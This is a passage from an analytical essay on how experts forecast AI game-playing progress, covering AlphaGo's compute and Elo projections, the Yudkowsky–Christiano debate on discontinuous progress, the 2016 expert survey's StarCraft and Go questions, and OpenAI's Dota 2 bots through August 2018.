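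The training hardware was less extraordinary than the cluster that played Fan Hui. The three stages of training took about 29 days on 50 GPUs, or four years on one. DeepMind also had to generate 30 million games for the value network, which one GPU could have done in well under a year at three to five milliseconds a move and 150 moves a game. A company with 64 GPUs could have repeated the final training run in a month or two. A hobbyist could not easily have trained AlphaGo, especially since DeepMind must have made many failed attempts before the final run.

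Data explains little of AlphaGo's lead over its rivals, since other researchers also had large collections of human games. Brundage asked whether AlphaGo could have become so strong without human games, and said that nobody would know until DeepMind trained a program by self-play alone. DeepMind later did so with AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules and self-play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that the program reached a rating of 5,185, about 2,000 points above the version that beat Fan Hui. This shows that a program could become that strong without human games, but not that the 2015 design could have done so.

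Staff is the hardest input to correct for. Brundage put the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, far more than had worked on any earlier Go program he knew of. Some of them, including Silver and Huang, already knew computer Go well. Brundage thought the result would have been more impressive if DeepMind had simply applied the algorithm it used for Atari video games. That is a fair point about the generality of the method, but it doesn't show how many Elo points the extra researchers added. The contrast with Facebook suggests that the team mattered a lot, because Facebook had plenty of GPUs and access to the same published research. But Facebook also started with less experience of computer Go, so team size was not the only difference.

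### The projection to Lee Sedol

Brundage then used the scaling study to forecast AlphaGo's strength in the match against Lee Sedol. DeepMind had given AlphaGo two seconds a move in the study, but it would have about five minutes a move in the match. Brundage treated extra time like extra GPUs, extended the relationship between GPUs and Elo rating, and arrived at a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He concluded that more computing time alone "may be sufficient".

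Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or 7.2 doublings. AlphaGo would have to gain 46 points per doubling to raise its rating from 3,168 to 3,500. That is close to the 42 per doubling in the last step of the study, so the projection was plausible, but it assumed constant returns, as Brundage acknowledged. If the first doubling added 42 points and each later doubling added a fifth less than the one before, AlphaGo would reach only about 3,340 and win 28 or 29 percent of its games against a player rated 3,500.

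AlphaGo's starting rating was also uncertain, because DeepMind tied its scale to human ratings through ten games with Fan Hui. AlphaGo won all five formal games but only three of the five informal ones, which were played with less time. Eight wins in ten are compatible with a true winning rate from about 49 to 94 percent, which would put AlphaGo's rating between 2,900 and 3,400 before any adjustment for extra time. The results fit Brundage's assumption that longer games would favour the program, but five games of each kind are too few to establish it.

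The match did not test the projection, because DeepMind had changed the program. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* lists the version from the 2016 paper as number 13 and the one that played in Seoul as number 18. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* rates AlphaGo at 3,144 points for the Fan Hui match and 3,739 for the Lee match, a gain of almost 600 points, or 2.6 amateur dan, in five months.

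Brundage expected improvements of this kind. Hassabis had said that DeepMind was working on every part of the program, and Brundage noted that Hassabis could see how the new version did against the old one and still seemed confident. He therefore gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of beating Lee, when public forecasting sites put its chances at 61 to 65 percent. Brundage's method was useful even though the constant-returns assumption went untested, because he used published measurements to show that AlphaGo was already within reach of Lee. Lee had missed this when he read the records of five games.

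### How large was the jump?

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has a standard measure of sudden progress, set out in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The size of a jump is the number of years the improvement would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years it actually took. A jump of ten years is a "moderate" discontinuity and one of a hundred years is "large". The investigation's case studies include chess but not Go. *Historic trends in chess AI*, also by AI Impacts, finds a four-year jump in the best chess program's rating in 2008, but no jump of ten years.

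The table below applies the same calculation to Go. It assumes that programs had been improving by one dan a year and converts ratings at 230 points per dan. The figure for Master, the version that beat Ke Jie, is approximate and comes from DeepMind (2017). One column starts from March 2012, when Zen reached 6-dan, and the other from October 2015, when the best programs were still at about that level.

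| Version | Elo rating | Dan above Crazy Stone | Years ahead, from 2012 | Years ahead, from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 3,140 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 3,739 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| AlphaGo Master, May 2017 | about 4,800 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 10.9 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 | 14.2 | 8.6 | 12.2 |

The program that beat Fan Hui was less than two years ahead of the trend line from 2012. It looked much more sudden to people who had just seen programs make no progress for over three years. By AI Impacts' rule, which compares each new record with the last one, the program jumped ahead by 5.3 years' worth of progress, slightly more than the jump in chess and well short of ten years. No later version made a bigger jump.

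But this result depends on the assumed rate. From 2012 to January 2016, progress was slower, at 0.26 dan a year. At that rate, 5.3 dan is 20 years of progress, and AlphaGo easily counts as a moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts also asks whether the earlier trend was regular enough for a break to be clear. In Go it was not, because progress slowed after 2012.

AlphaGo's level was hard to judge even after its early wins over Lee. Yudkowsky (2016) added a note to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* saying that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the essay. He thought people might not know for several years what truly superhuman Go looked like. The large lead in the table's last two rows appeared only in 2017.

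### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky regards AlphaGo as evidence that AI can improve suddenly even when its technology develops gradually. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that a program with 19 of the 20 key insights behind a later program may not be 95 percent as good. He wrote that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and yet "broke trends on Go performance".

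DeepMind's own tests partly support him. Without the value network, which was new, the single-machine version had a rating of 2,416. If the cluster had added the same 250 points to that version as it did to the full program, its rating would have been about 2,670, enough to win roughly one game in five against Fan Hui. The full program on the cluster, with the value network, had a rating of 3,140 and should have won about four in five.

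This also suggests that a forecaster who knew about the 2014 networks and the size of Google's cluster, but not about the value network, could have predicted a program about one dan weaker than Fan Hui. The win in October 2015 would have surprised them, but a win a year or two later would not. The value network added about two dan of playing strength, which is a substantial gain but not a new kind of ability.

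Issawiki raises the questions of how good DeepMind's second-best attempt was and whether progress was also sudden inside the company. The tests cannot settle either question, because they compare versions of the finished program with parts removed. They do not show the order in which DeepMind added those parts or how many other designs it discarded.

In a 2021 discussion that included Cotra, Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that rapid progress was possible because Go had received "extremely little investment" before DeepMind. He expects abrupt gains in small fields that suddenly attract money, and steadier gains in large industries where many firms have already tried the obvious improvements.

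His first figures put AlphaGo close to the historical trend. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and he estimated that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, almost four years earlier. He attributed one of those stones to more computing power during play. He then added another eight stones for AlphaGo Zero (which he called AlphaZero) and estimated that DeepMind had ended up five or six years ahead of schedule.

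Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit in hindsight because they made the past seem predictable. He also doubted that AlphaGo Zero could be eight stones better than AlphaGo, since he would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not beat Lee after giving him a nine-stone handicap. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed difference in Elo rating, not an actual handicap, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo.

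When Christiano redid the calculation in Elo points, his estimate went up. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and something for ratings based on self-play, which tend to exaggerate differences at the top. That left seven to nine years, but he settled on ten. Yudkowsky's objection to measuring in stones was mistaken in detail, but it led Christiano to double his estimate.

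The staffing figures fit Christiano's explanation well. A team of 15 to 20 people entered a field where teams of one or two were normal, and progress sped up at once. But his explanation is also easy to apply after the fact, because almost any surprising success comes from a group that tried something few others had. Go was a famous problem with decades of research behind it, and in 2014 it was not obviously neglected. Issawiki asks whether Go would have progressed smoothly if there had been money in it. Testing Christiano's explanation would require that comparison, which nobody can now make.

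DeepMind's work on Go in 2014 gave forecasters some warning that investment was coming. But they could infer little about how much money would go into a board game from the price Google had paid for the company, reportedly more than $500 million according to a University of Alberta timeline. DeepMind gave the size of AlphaGo's cluster in its January 2016 paper, three months after the program beat Fan Hui.

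## What was expected of AI in StarCraft and Dota 2, 2016 to 2017

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, several AI experts, including Demis Hassabis, named StarCraft as the next game to try. StarCraft is a war game made by Blizzard. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army in real time, and sees only the ground near their own units and buildings. Like Dota 2, it has hidden information, long games and a huge number of possible actions. No program played either game well in 2016, and many people recorded their expectations before any did.

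### The 2016 survey

The largest set of forecasts comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do a few tasks chosen at random from a list of 32. Only 24 people answered the StarCraft question.

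AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defines the StarCraft task as beating "the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", with the program "given a video of the screen". A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of being feasible. Their median answers were two, five and ten years. Others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years, and their median answers were 70, 90 and 99 percent. The first group therefore put the chance within ten years at 90 percent, and the second put it at 70 percent. The groups differed much less on when the chance would reach 50 percent. The first group's median was five years, and a constant chance of about 11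 percent a year, which fits the second group's answers closely, reaches 50 percent after 5.8 years.

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a median of six years, or mid-2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which compares the 2016 answers with those from a 2019 survey, gives a 25 percent chance by mid-2020, 50 percent by early 2023 and 75 percent by early 2027. There were 24 respondents, so a few different answers could have moved the median by a year or more.

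### The Go question

Two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the survey asked experts when a program would beat the best Go players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". According to the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with about 50,000 in Lee Sedol's life. Respondents were therefore estimating when a program could win after training on 2,000 times fewer games than AlphaGo. Press coverage wrongly claimed that they had not expected a computer to beat people at Go until about 2027.

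The published medians also differ from 2027. Respondents asked for a year put a 50 percent chance 8.5 years away, at the end of 2024. Those asked for probabilities gave 10 percent within ten years, 25 percent within 20 and 60 percent within 50, which puts the 50 percent point about 40 years away. Averaging all the respondents' probability curves puts it 17.6 years away, at about the start of 2034. The respondents probably had no settled view, since the form of the question could change the answer from 8.5 years to 40.

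### Too early or too late?

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) records that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, beat the professional player MaNa in December 2018. If that win counts, the surveyed researchers had been too cautious. It may not, because MaNa was a strong professional but not the best in the world, and AlphaStar read the game's data directly instead of watching the screen.

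If it does count, the task must have been feasible by December 2017, a year and a half after the survey, because "feasible" meant achievable within a year's work. The researchers who named years had given it a 10 percent chance of being feasible within two years, so on this reading they were much too pessimistic.

Judged by the exact wording of the StarCraft task, the forecasts were slightly too optimistic. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, both from 2023, marked the task as not yet done. By then the 50 percent date had passed, even allowing an extra year for a laboratory to do the work.

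The table gives the survey's other game-playing tasks too. The medians come from Grace and colleagues and the outcomes from Alexander.

| Task | Median, in years from 2016 | Done by 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | Yes, 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 6 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 6.6 | No |
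| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | No |
| Play a random computer game like a novice after ten minutes | 12.4 | No |
| Beat the best Go players with human amounts of training | 17.6 | No |

The 50 percent dates for four of these tasks had passed by early 2023, and only the poker task had been done. *Scoring forecasts* found the same pattern across the whole survey, with AI progressing faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. The survey therefore offers little evidence that machine learning researchers generally underestimated game-playing programs, at least after they had seen AlphaGo win. But most of these tasks set conditions on training or input that a laboratory had no reason to meet if it only wanted to beat a champion.

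The respondents may also have known less than their accuracy suggests. When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, respondents put the poker task at 2027, although the program Pluribus had already satisfied Alexander's judges in 2019. Alexander suspects that respondents partly name a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem. A forecast made that way can turn out accurate because of when the survey was taken.

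### Players and StarCraft researchers

People who worked on StarCraft programs knew that the programs were weak. Around the time of the Lee Sedol match, the founder of a yearly competition for StarCraft bots wrote in Game Developer that the best bots had reached a D+ rating on ICCup, an online ladder. He thought this was impressive given the strength of the ladder's players, but said the bots were still far below even the reserve players on professional teams. He did not predict when bots would reach expert level.

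DeepMind entered the field publicly on 4 November 2016, when Vinyals (2016) announced in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment* that the two companies would open the game to researchers. According to PCGamesN, Vinyals said they were "still a long way" from challenging a professional.

In spring 2017, a reporter interviewed two top Korean players about AI for MIT Technology Review's *StarCraft Pros Are Ready to Battle AI*. One of them, Byun Hyun Woo, the 24-year-old winner of the 2016 world championship series, did not think AI could beat a professional, "at least not in my lifetime". He pointed out that a StarCraft player cannot see the whole field and has to respond quickly to surprises, which AlphaGo did not seem good at. He also thought it was still hard to build a program good at both short-term and long-term decisions.

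Lee Jaedong, a recently retired professional, was less confident, because a program never tires and can act much faster. Top players issue several hundred commands a minute, while a program can issue tens of thousands. Lee wanted a limit on the program's speed in any match. Byun did not, because he thought a limit would defeat the purpose of setting the best human against the best AI. Any forecast depends on whether there is a limit, because a program with unlimited speed could make up for poor strategy. Beating a professional could then have been much easier than Byun's reasons implied.

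Dave Churchill, a computer scientist who had run the bot competition for six years, gave the article's only dated forecast. He expected a program to beat a professional like Byun or Lee within five to ten years. At the time, the competition's bots played at a "low amateur" level and had never beaten a proficient human. But he warned that most Go experts would have said "five to ten years" a month before AlphaGo appeared. His warning was justified, since AlphaStar beat MaNa less than two years later.

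The shorter end of Churchill's range was a common guess. Motherboard reported that AI researchers expected DeepMind's program to beat a human on equal terms in about five years, though at the time it could not beat even the easiest opponent built into the game. The article did not name the researchers or explain how they arrived at the figure. The main reasons people gave for the difficulty were those in the survey question. Wired's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* explained that a player must guess an opponent's plans from partial evidence, and that a program could not rely as heavily on searching through possibilities as in chess and Go.

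These reasons explain why StarCraft was harder than Go, but not why it should take five years rather than two or twenty. The lack of anything like the KGS ranks also handicapped forecasters, who had used those ranks to extrapolate the progress of Go programs. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) found that he had done best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts. His Brier score for the year was 0.22, slightly better than chance.

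Even Vinyals, the person closest to the work, was unsure whether DeepMind's program would beat the very best players. "I cannot predict whether we will be able to beat them or not," he said in an interview published in March 2018 (Groot, 2018, *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team*). He did think the approach would scale well, because a program that learned for itself could acquire far more tactics than anyone could write by hand. An earlier bot he had worked on at Berkeley knew two or three opening plans at most. DeepMind's program beat MaNa nine months after the interview was published.

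### OpenAI's one-against-one bot

OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced on 11 August that a bot had beaten Dendi, a former world champion, on the main stage of The International. Few outsiders had expected this. At the time, the StarCraft researchers' programs were still losing to the easiest built-in opponent.

The match was one-against-one, a format some tournaments use. Both sides controlled the same hero, Shadow Fiend, and a player won by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days later, the bot played under standard tournament rules, with no simplifications for the bot. It received only the information a human player could see, through a programming interface. It acted about as often as a person but reacted much faster.

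The bot trained mainly by self-play. Its developers rewarded it partly for winning and partly for simpler things, such as staying healthy and landing the killing blow on "creeps", the computer-controlled soldiers that each side sends out. They also limited its items to a few dozen sets in training and picked one set for the matches. They trained it separately to "creep block", which means walking in front of its own soldiers at the start to slow them down.

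The announcement stated that the bot did not use imitation learning, but this was apparently not quite true of its creep blocking. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a podcast from November, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman recalled training a network to copy experts' creep blocking from recorded games, which a colleague then improved with reinforcement learning. Creep blocking takes place only in the first moments of a game, and nobody has suggested that it decided the matches.

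The bot improved quickly. In early June it beat a tester who was weaker than about 85 percent of Dota players. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional rated above 99.99 percent of them. A month later it was playing professionals, with these results:

| Date, August 2017 | Opponent | Score, bot first |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Blitz, a former professional | 3–0 |
| 7 | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
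| 7 | CC&C | 3–0 |
| 9 | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| 10 | Sumail, the top one-against-one player | 6–0 |
| 11 | Dendi | 2–0 |

Brockman remembered putting OpenAI's odds of winning at about 50/50 before the event. Sam Altman, another co-founder, said the team's estimates changed from night to night, between no chance and certain victory, and were clearly miscalibrated.

After losing to the bot on 7 August, the professionals Blitz, Pajkatt and CC&C all predicted that Sumail would work out how to beat it. Arteezy thought so too after his ten losses on 9 August. Sumail then lost all six of his games and called the bot unbeatable, but he won two games out of three against the previous day's version. Arteezy may have judged the bot he faced correctly, and been wrong only because OpenAI kept training it. Lee Sedol had made the same mistake with AlphaGo, though AlphaGo had five months to improve and the Dota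 2 bot had a day. The version that beat Dendi won 60 percent of its games against the previous day's version, a gain of about 70 Elo points.

### How people beat it

Pajkatt won his game on 7 August by buying a magic wand early. The wand stores charges that a player can spend to recover health in a fight. The bot was very good at calculating who would win a fight, but it had never trained against an early wand. OpenAI added the wand to the list of items used in training, and the bot learned to handle it through further self-play.

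On 9 August the newest version of the bot kept taking unnecessary damage at the start of each game. OpenAI's semi-professional tester called it broken, tried to show how easily he could kill it, and lost five times in a row. The bot had learned to look weak and then turn on opponents who attacked. This was a poor strategy against opponents who did not attack, so the team used an older version for the opening and the newer one for the rest of the game. They finished 20 minutes before Arteezy arrived. After a few more hours of self-play, the bot learned not to rely on the trick.

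OpenAI then set the bot up on about 50 computers at the tournament and let people try to beat it by any means. They played over 1,000 games and found three ways to win:

- A player could lure the bot's creeps away as they appeared, until dozens of them were chasing the player around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell without them.
- A player could buy two cheap items that made their hero faster and its attacks more harmful, score an early kill, and then use that lead to get a second.
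- A very skilled player could kill the bot at the start by landing several of Shadow Fiend's main attacks in quick succession.

The last of these is closer to good play than to a trick, but the first left the bot helpless in a situation it had never encountered in training. The bot won 27 of its 30 recorded games against professionals, counting the three Sumail played against the older version. Those results are weak evidence of how it would cope with someone who had time to look for gaps.

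One professional did have time to play hundreds of games against the bot, and by November he was winning between 20 and 30 percent. Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the project, told Y Combinator that this player had not found an exploit but had become "essentially as good as the bot". That overstates his skill, since a player who wins 20 to 30 percent of games is about 150 to 240 Elo points behind the opponent.

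### The step to five-against-five

The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan assessed the result in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* on 12 August, before OpenAI had explained how the bot worked. He guessed that it could play only Shadow Fiend against Shadow Fiend, read the game through Valve's programming interface, and received partial rewards along the way. OpenAI's later account largely confirmed these guesses. He also suspected that there had been few breakthroughs, just "grunt work" to get a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train. His best guess for the algorithm was PPO.

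Irpan did not think this approach would extend to the full game. He could imagine reinforcement learning handling one-against-one play, which depended mostly on precise control of a single hero, but he expected the larger strategic decisions to be hard. "With current approaches, we can't solve StarCraft, and we can't solve Dota 2," he wrote. He thought both games needed new ideas, and many researchers believed these would have to come from hierarchical reinforcement learning.

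Irpan's caution was reasonable, since a bot that had mastered one hero on one part of the map had not demonstrated teamwork or planning half an hour ahead. This made the August result weak evidence that existing methods would succeed. But to conclude that they would fail, Irpan needed some reason to think that more training would not be enough, and his post relied mostly on the general observation that reinforcement learning programs tended to lack long-term planning.

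Some people drew the opposite conclusion. In December 2017, in the forum thread *Boxer AlphaGo wont beat humans in StarCraft*, a member called Excludos found it absurd to expect StarCraft to take another five to ten years when an AI had beaten some of the best Dota players after two weeks of training. He was right that StarCraft would take less time, but the two weeks covered only the final training run. A team that grew to about ten people had been working on the Dota project since the end of 2016, and the bot had not played the full game.

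OpenAI's public statements were closer to Irpan's view. In August it called five-against-five "an ocean of complexity" and expected to have to "further push the limits of AI". It proposed to start by imitating people and had collected 5.8 million expert games to do so, though OpenAI Five was later trained without imitation. It also warned that the bot's weaknesses would matter more in the full game, where a program must constantly handle strange situations. Sidor called five-against-five "one giant exploit" because so much of it involves appearing where the other team does not expect you.

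But by November the team had also seen a reinforcement learning bot, after a week or two of work, beat a Dota bot that an engineer had spent three months writing by hand. Sidor said that the quickest way to improve was usually to scale up algorithms they already had, and that research on machine learning itself had taken only a few person-weeks. Brockman expected hardware for neural networks to get faster than people thought, which would allow larger models with new abilities. Neither claimed that this would be enough for five-against-five games.

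OpenAI gave no date or probability when it announced its goal of competing with the top human teams, and Irpan gave neither for his prediction. No dated or numerical forecast for the full game is known from 2017, by researchers or by professional players. The only expectation that can be tested is therefore the one about method, that a program would need more than a larger version of what OpenAI already had.

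## OpenAI Five: what was expected and what happened, 2018 to 2019

In June 2018, ten months after its one-against-one bot beat Dendi, OpenAI announced that a team of five neural networks had started beating amateurs at a restricted version of five-against-five Dota 2. It had trained them with a larger version of the system behind the earlier bot. OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning researchers, "including ourselves", had generally believed that games this long would require fundamental advances, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning.

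OpenAI cited no survey, so it is unclear how many researchers believed this. Irpan, who had no part in the project, is one example. He had expected the full game to need new ideas, and in his comments on the announcement he joked that everyone who does reinforcement learning eventually decides that the field needs to solve hierarchical reinforcement learning.

### Why long games looked too hard

A program that acts 7.5 times a second has to connect two events 13,500 steps apart to learn from a decision whose benefit comes half an hour later. With a discount factor of γ, the weight of a later reward halves every ln 2 / (−ln γ) steps.

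OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during the training run it described in June. For γ = 0.998, the half-life is 0.6931/0.002002 = 346 steps, or 46 seconds at 7.5 steps per second. For γ = 0.9997, it is 0.6931/0.00030005 = 2,310 steps, or 308 seconds, just over five minutes. The table also includes 0.99, the value in the paper that introduced PPO, and 0.99984, which *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives for the finished program.

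| Discount factor | Half-life in steps | Half-life at 7.5 steps a second | Weight of a reward 30 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 9 seconds | about 10^−59 |
| 0.998 | 346 | 46 seconds | about 2 × 10^−12 |
| 0.9997 | 2,310 | 5 minutes 8 seconds | 1.7% |
| 0.99984 | 4,370 | 9 minutes 42 seconds | 12% |

With either of the two smaller factors, a win half an hour away counts for almost nothing. But a larger factor makes learning noisier, because the total reward after an action also depends on thousands of later actions by both teams. If every step adds the same amount of independent noise, the variance of the discounted total is proportional to 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 for a factor of 0.99 and 1,667 for 0.9997. A program that learned directly from these totals would therefore need about 33 times as much data with the larger factor to estimate the effect of one action equally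 precisely.

Hierarchical methods seemed likely to avoid this problem by planning in fewer, longer steps. Suppose one part of the program chose a plan, such as attacking a particular tower, every 30 seconds, and another part carried it out. A 45-minute game would then involve 90 plans instead of 20,000 actions. Even with a discount factor of 0.99 per plan, the half-life would be 69 plans, or more than half an hour.

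OpenAI compared its five-minute half-life with half a second, which it gave as the longest half-life in the PPO paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). This comparison exaggerates the advance. All the paper's listed settings for simulated robots and Atari games have a discount factor of 0.99, or a half-life of 69 steps. Those steps take half a second for a simulated robot that acts about 140 times a second, but 4.6 seconds for Atari programs, which usually act about 15 times a second.

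Because a learning algorithm works in steps rather than seconds, the 33-fold increase in steps, from 69 to 2,310, measures the difficulty better than the 600-fold increase in time. OpenAI also mentioned another paper, *Observe and Look Further*, that had used a half-life of 46 seconds. At the usual Atari rate, that is about 690 steps, a little under a third of OpenAI Five's 2,310.

### How OpenAI trained the program

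OpenAI trained OpenAI Five with ordinary proximal policy optimization (PPO), without a hierarchy. PPO keeps each change to the program's behaviour small. Once an action had become 20 percent more likely, raising its probability further on the same data did not improve the training objective.

In June 2018 OpenAI Five ran on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores, and played about 180 years of Dota a day. It played 80 percent of its games against its current self and 20 percent against older versions, so that it could still beat strategies it had stopped using.

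The finished system learned from slices of play about 34 seconds long, as Berner and colleagues describe, so it didn't have to wait for a game to end. At the end of each slice, it used the network's own estimate of future reward in place of the rewards from the rest of the game. Better estimates for late positions improved the estimates for earlier ones, so information about what wins a game could spread backwards over many games. OpenAI had first tried collecting whole games, but the data was hours old by the time it reached the learning machines, and it was often useless or harmful.

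Most rewards also came long before the end of a game. The program earned points for gold, experience and health, and lost a point when a hero died. Destroying a tower earned 2.25 to 4.5 points, destroying a barracks 6, and winning the game 5. Heroes become far stronger during a game and would otherwise earn most of their reward late, so OpenAI reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40 percent for each ten minutes of play. It also subtracted the other team's average reward, because anything that helps one team hurts the other.

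A setting called "team spirit" controlled how much the five heroes shared their rewards. With team spirit τ, a hero received (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. OpenAI started with a low value, so that each hero could learn from the results of its own actions, and raised it to 1 during training. The five networks had no separate communication channel.

These rewards made the long game easier than the half-lives suggest, since a program that collects gold and destroys towers is usually on its way to winning. Berner and colleagues tested how much the rewards mattered by training a small version whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written bot and 254 for the version that beat the champions. On this scale, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 percent of games. The small version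 learned much more slowly than one with the usual rewards. However, it had far less training than the full program, so the test does not show how good it could have become.

Hand-written rules decided which items the heroes bought, in what order they improved their abilities, and where the courier went. During training, OpenAI varied the items at random so that the program would meet opponents with unfamiliar equipment. Some of the replacement items came from records of what human players usually buy. According to Berner and colleagues, these records were the only data from human games that the system relied on.

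OpenAI randomised other things too, including the heroes' health, speed and starting level. It had begun doing this in 2017, when an early agent could beat other bots but struggled against people. Randomisation also helped the agents learn to kill Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither team. Heroes that attacked it early in training always lost, and the agents might have learned to avoid it permanently. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health at random between zero and full, so that the heroes sometimes killed it and received the reward. OpenAI also randomly assigned heroes to particular paths across the map and penalised them for leaving, but a later test found little benefit.

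### The test matches of June 2018

The rules of OpenAI Five's matches came closer to those of the normal game over time. The table lists the main differences that remained at each stage. Wards are objects that players place to see part of the map, and illusions are copies of a hero that can fool an opponent.

| When | Heroes | Other differences from normal play |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 5, the same for both teams | No wards, Roshan or invisibility; several couriers |
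| 5 August 2018 | 18 | A courier for each hero that opponents could not kill; no illusions |
| 22–23 August 2018 | 18, with line-ups from a third party | No illusions |
| 13 April 2019 | 17 | No illusions or other items for controlling several units |

The program improved quickly that spring. In mid-May it split two games with the best team of OpenAI employees. By 6 June it was winning every game against that team, a team from the audience and a team of Valve employees. OpenAI then arranged informal games against an amateur team in the 93rd percentile of players and a semi-professional team in the 99th, "expecting to lose soundly". The program won two of its first three games against each.

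That was a large error, even though OpenAI gave no probability. If it had given the program a 25 percent chance of winning each game, and the games were independent, the program would have had about a 2 percent chance of winning at least two of three games against each of the two teams. The games were not independent, because a program strong enough to win one was likely to win more. The human teams were also playing a version of Dota that was unfamiliar to them but that the program had trained on.

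The program had other advantages. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reported that it reacted in about 80 milliseconds, faster than a person. It also received every visible unit's position and health as numbers at once, while a person has to click around to find them.

### Irpan's 50 percent

OpenAI next aimed to beat a team of top professionals at The International in August, with a limited set of heroes as the only restriction. It gave no probability, saying only that it had "a real shot". Irpan put the chance of beating a professional team there at about 50 percent.

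He saw no sign in OpenAI's published charts that the program had stopped improving, so he thought the question was whether it could improve enough in the 60 days left. A training run seemed to take between seven and 19 days, which left time for three to eight runs in a row. He worried more about the programming. A professional team could hardly play without wards and Roshan, so he assumed OpenAI would have to add both and train a new program from scratch. He also assumed it would lose some time to a serious bug.

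Irpan was most surprised that PPO could handle such a long game. He also came to credit hardware with more of the progress in AI. But he said the result had come only a little earlier than he expected. He had never given a date, so nobody can check this claim.

OpenAI removed the obstacles he had named. In July it announced that OpenAI Five could now use wards and fight Roshan, and that the teams no longer had to play the same fixed heroes. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bots remove 'significant' match restrictions* quoted OpenAI as saying that many commenters had thought these improvements "would take another year". The improvements took about a month. OpenAI did not identify the commenters or say how many there were, so this is weak evidence of what informed people expected. OpenAI also slowed the program's reactions to 200 milliseconds, much closer to a person's.

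### The match of 5 August

OpenAI Five then played a best-of-three match in San Francisco against Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander. All five ranked in the 99.95th percentile of players, and four had played professionally. Most of the spectators who spoke to PC Gamer for *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* said they did not know what to expect. Some thought the program would have obvious weaknesses, and others thought the players had no chance.

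The players were pessimistic about their chances. Merlini put them at "not zero", and Fogged suggested 20 percent, apparently as a half-joke. Filip Wolski of OpenAI thought the match could go either way. OpenAI Five won the first game in under 22 minutes and the second in under 25, while an even game takes about 45. Fogged's forecast has a Brier score of 0.2² = 0.04, which is good, but he had good reason to be modest in public before playing a machine.

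OpenAI also trained the program to estimate its chance of winning at any moment, and used the estimate at the start of a game to choose heroes. OpenAI (2018) reported that the estimate was 95 percent after the heroes had been picked for the first game, although the match looked about even to human observers. It was 76.2 percent for the second game. In the third, the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the program, the estimate was 2.9 percent, and the program lost.

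These three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.02, which is impressive, but they cover only three games, and the network had learned to predict games between copies of itself, not games against people. The choice of heroes also mattered a lot. When a hostile audience picked its heroes, the program lost to a team it had just beaten twice.

After the match, Fogged put his team's chances at about 5 percent if the program chose its own heroes again. Asked about The International, he said, "The bots will win." MoonMeander expected the professionals to lose a few games, then work out how to play and bring their chances close to 50 percent.

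### The losses at The International

On 9 August OpenAI Five played three private games against Team Secret, a leading professional team. It won the first in 17 minutes but lost the other two in 49 and 39 minutes, which gave OpenAI a reason to be less confident than Fogged.

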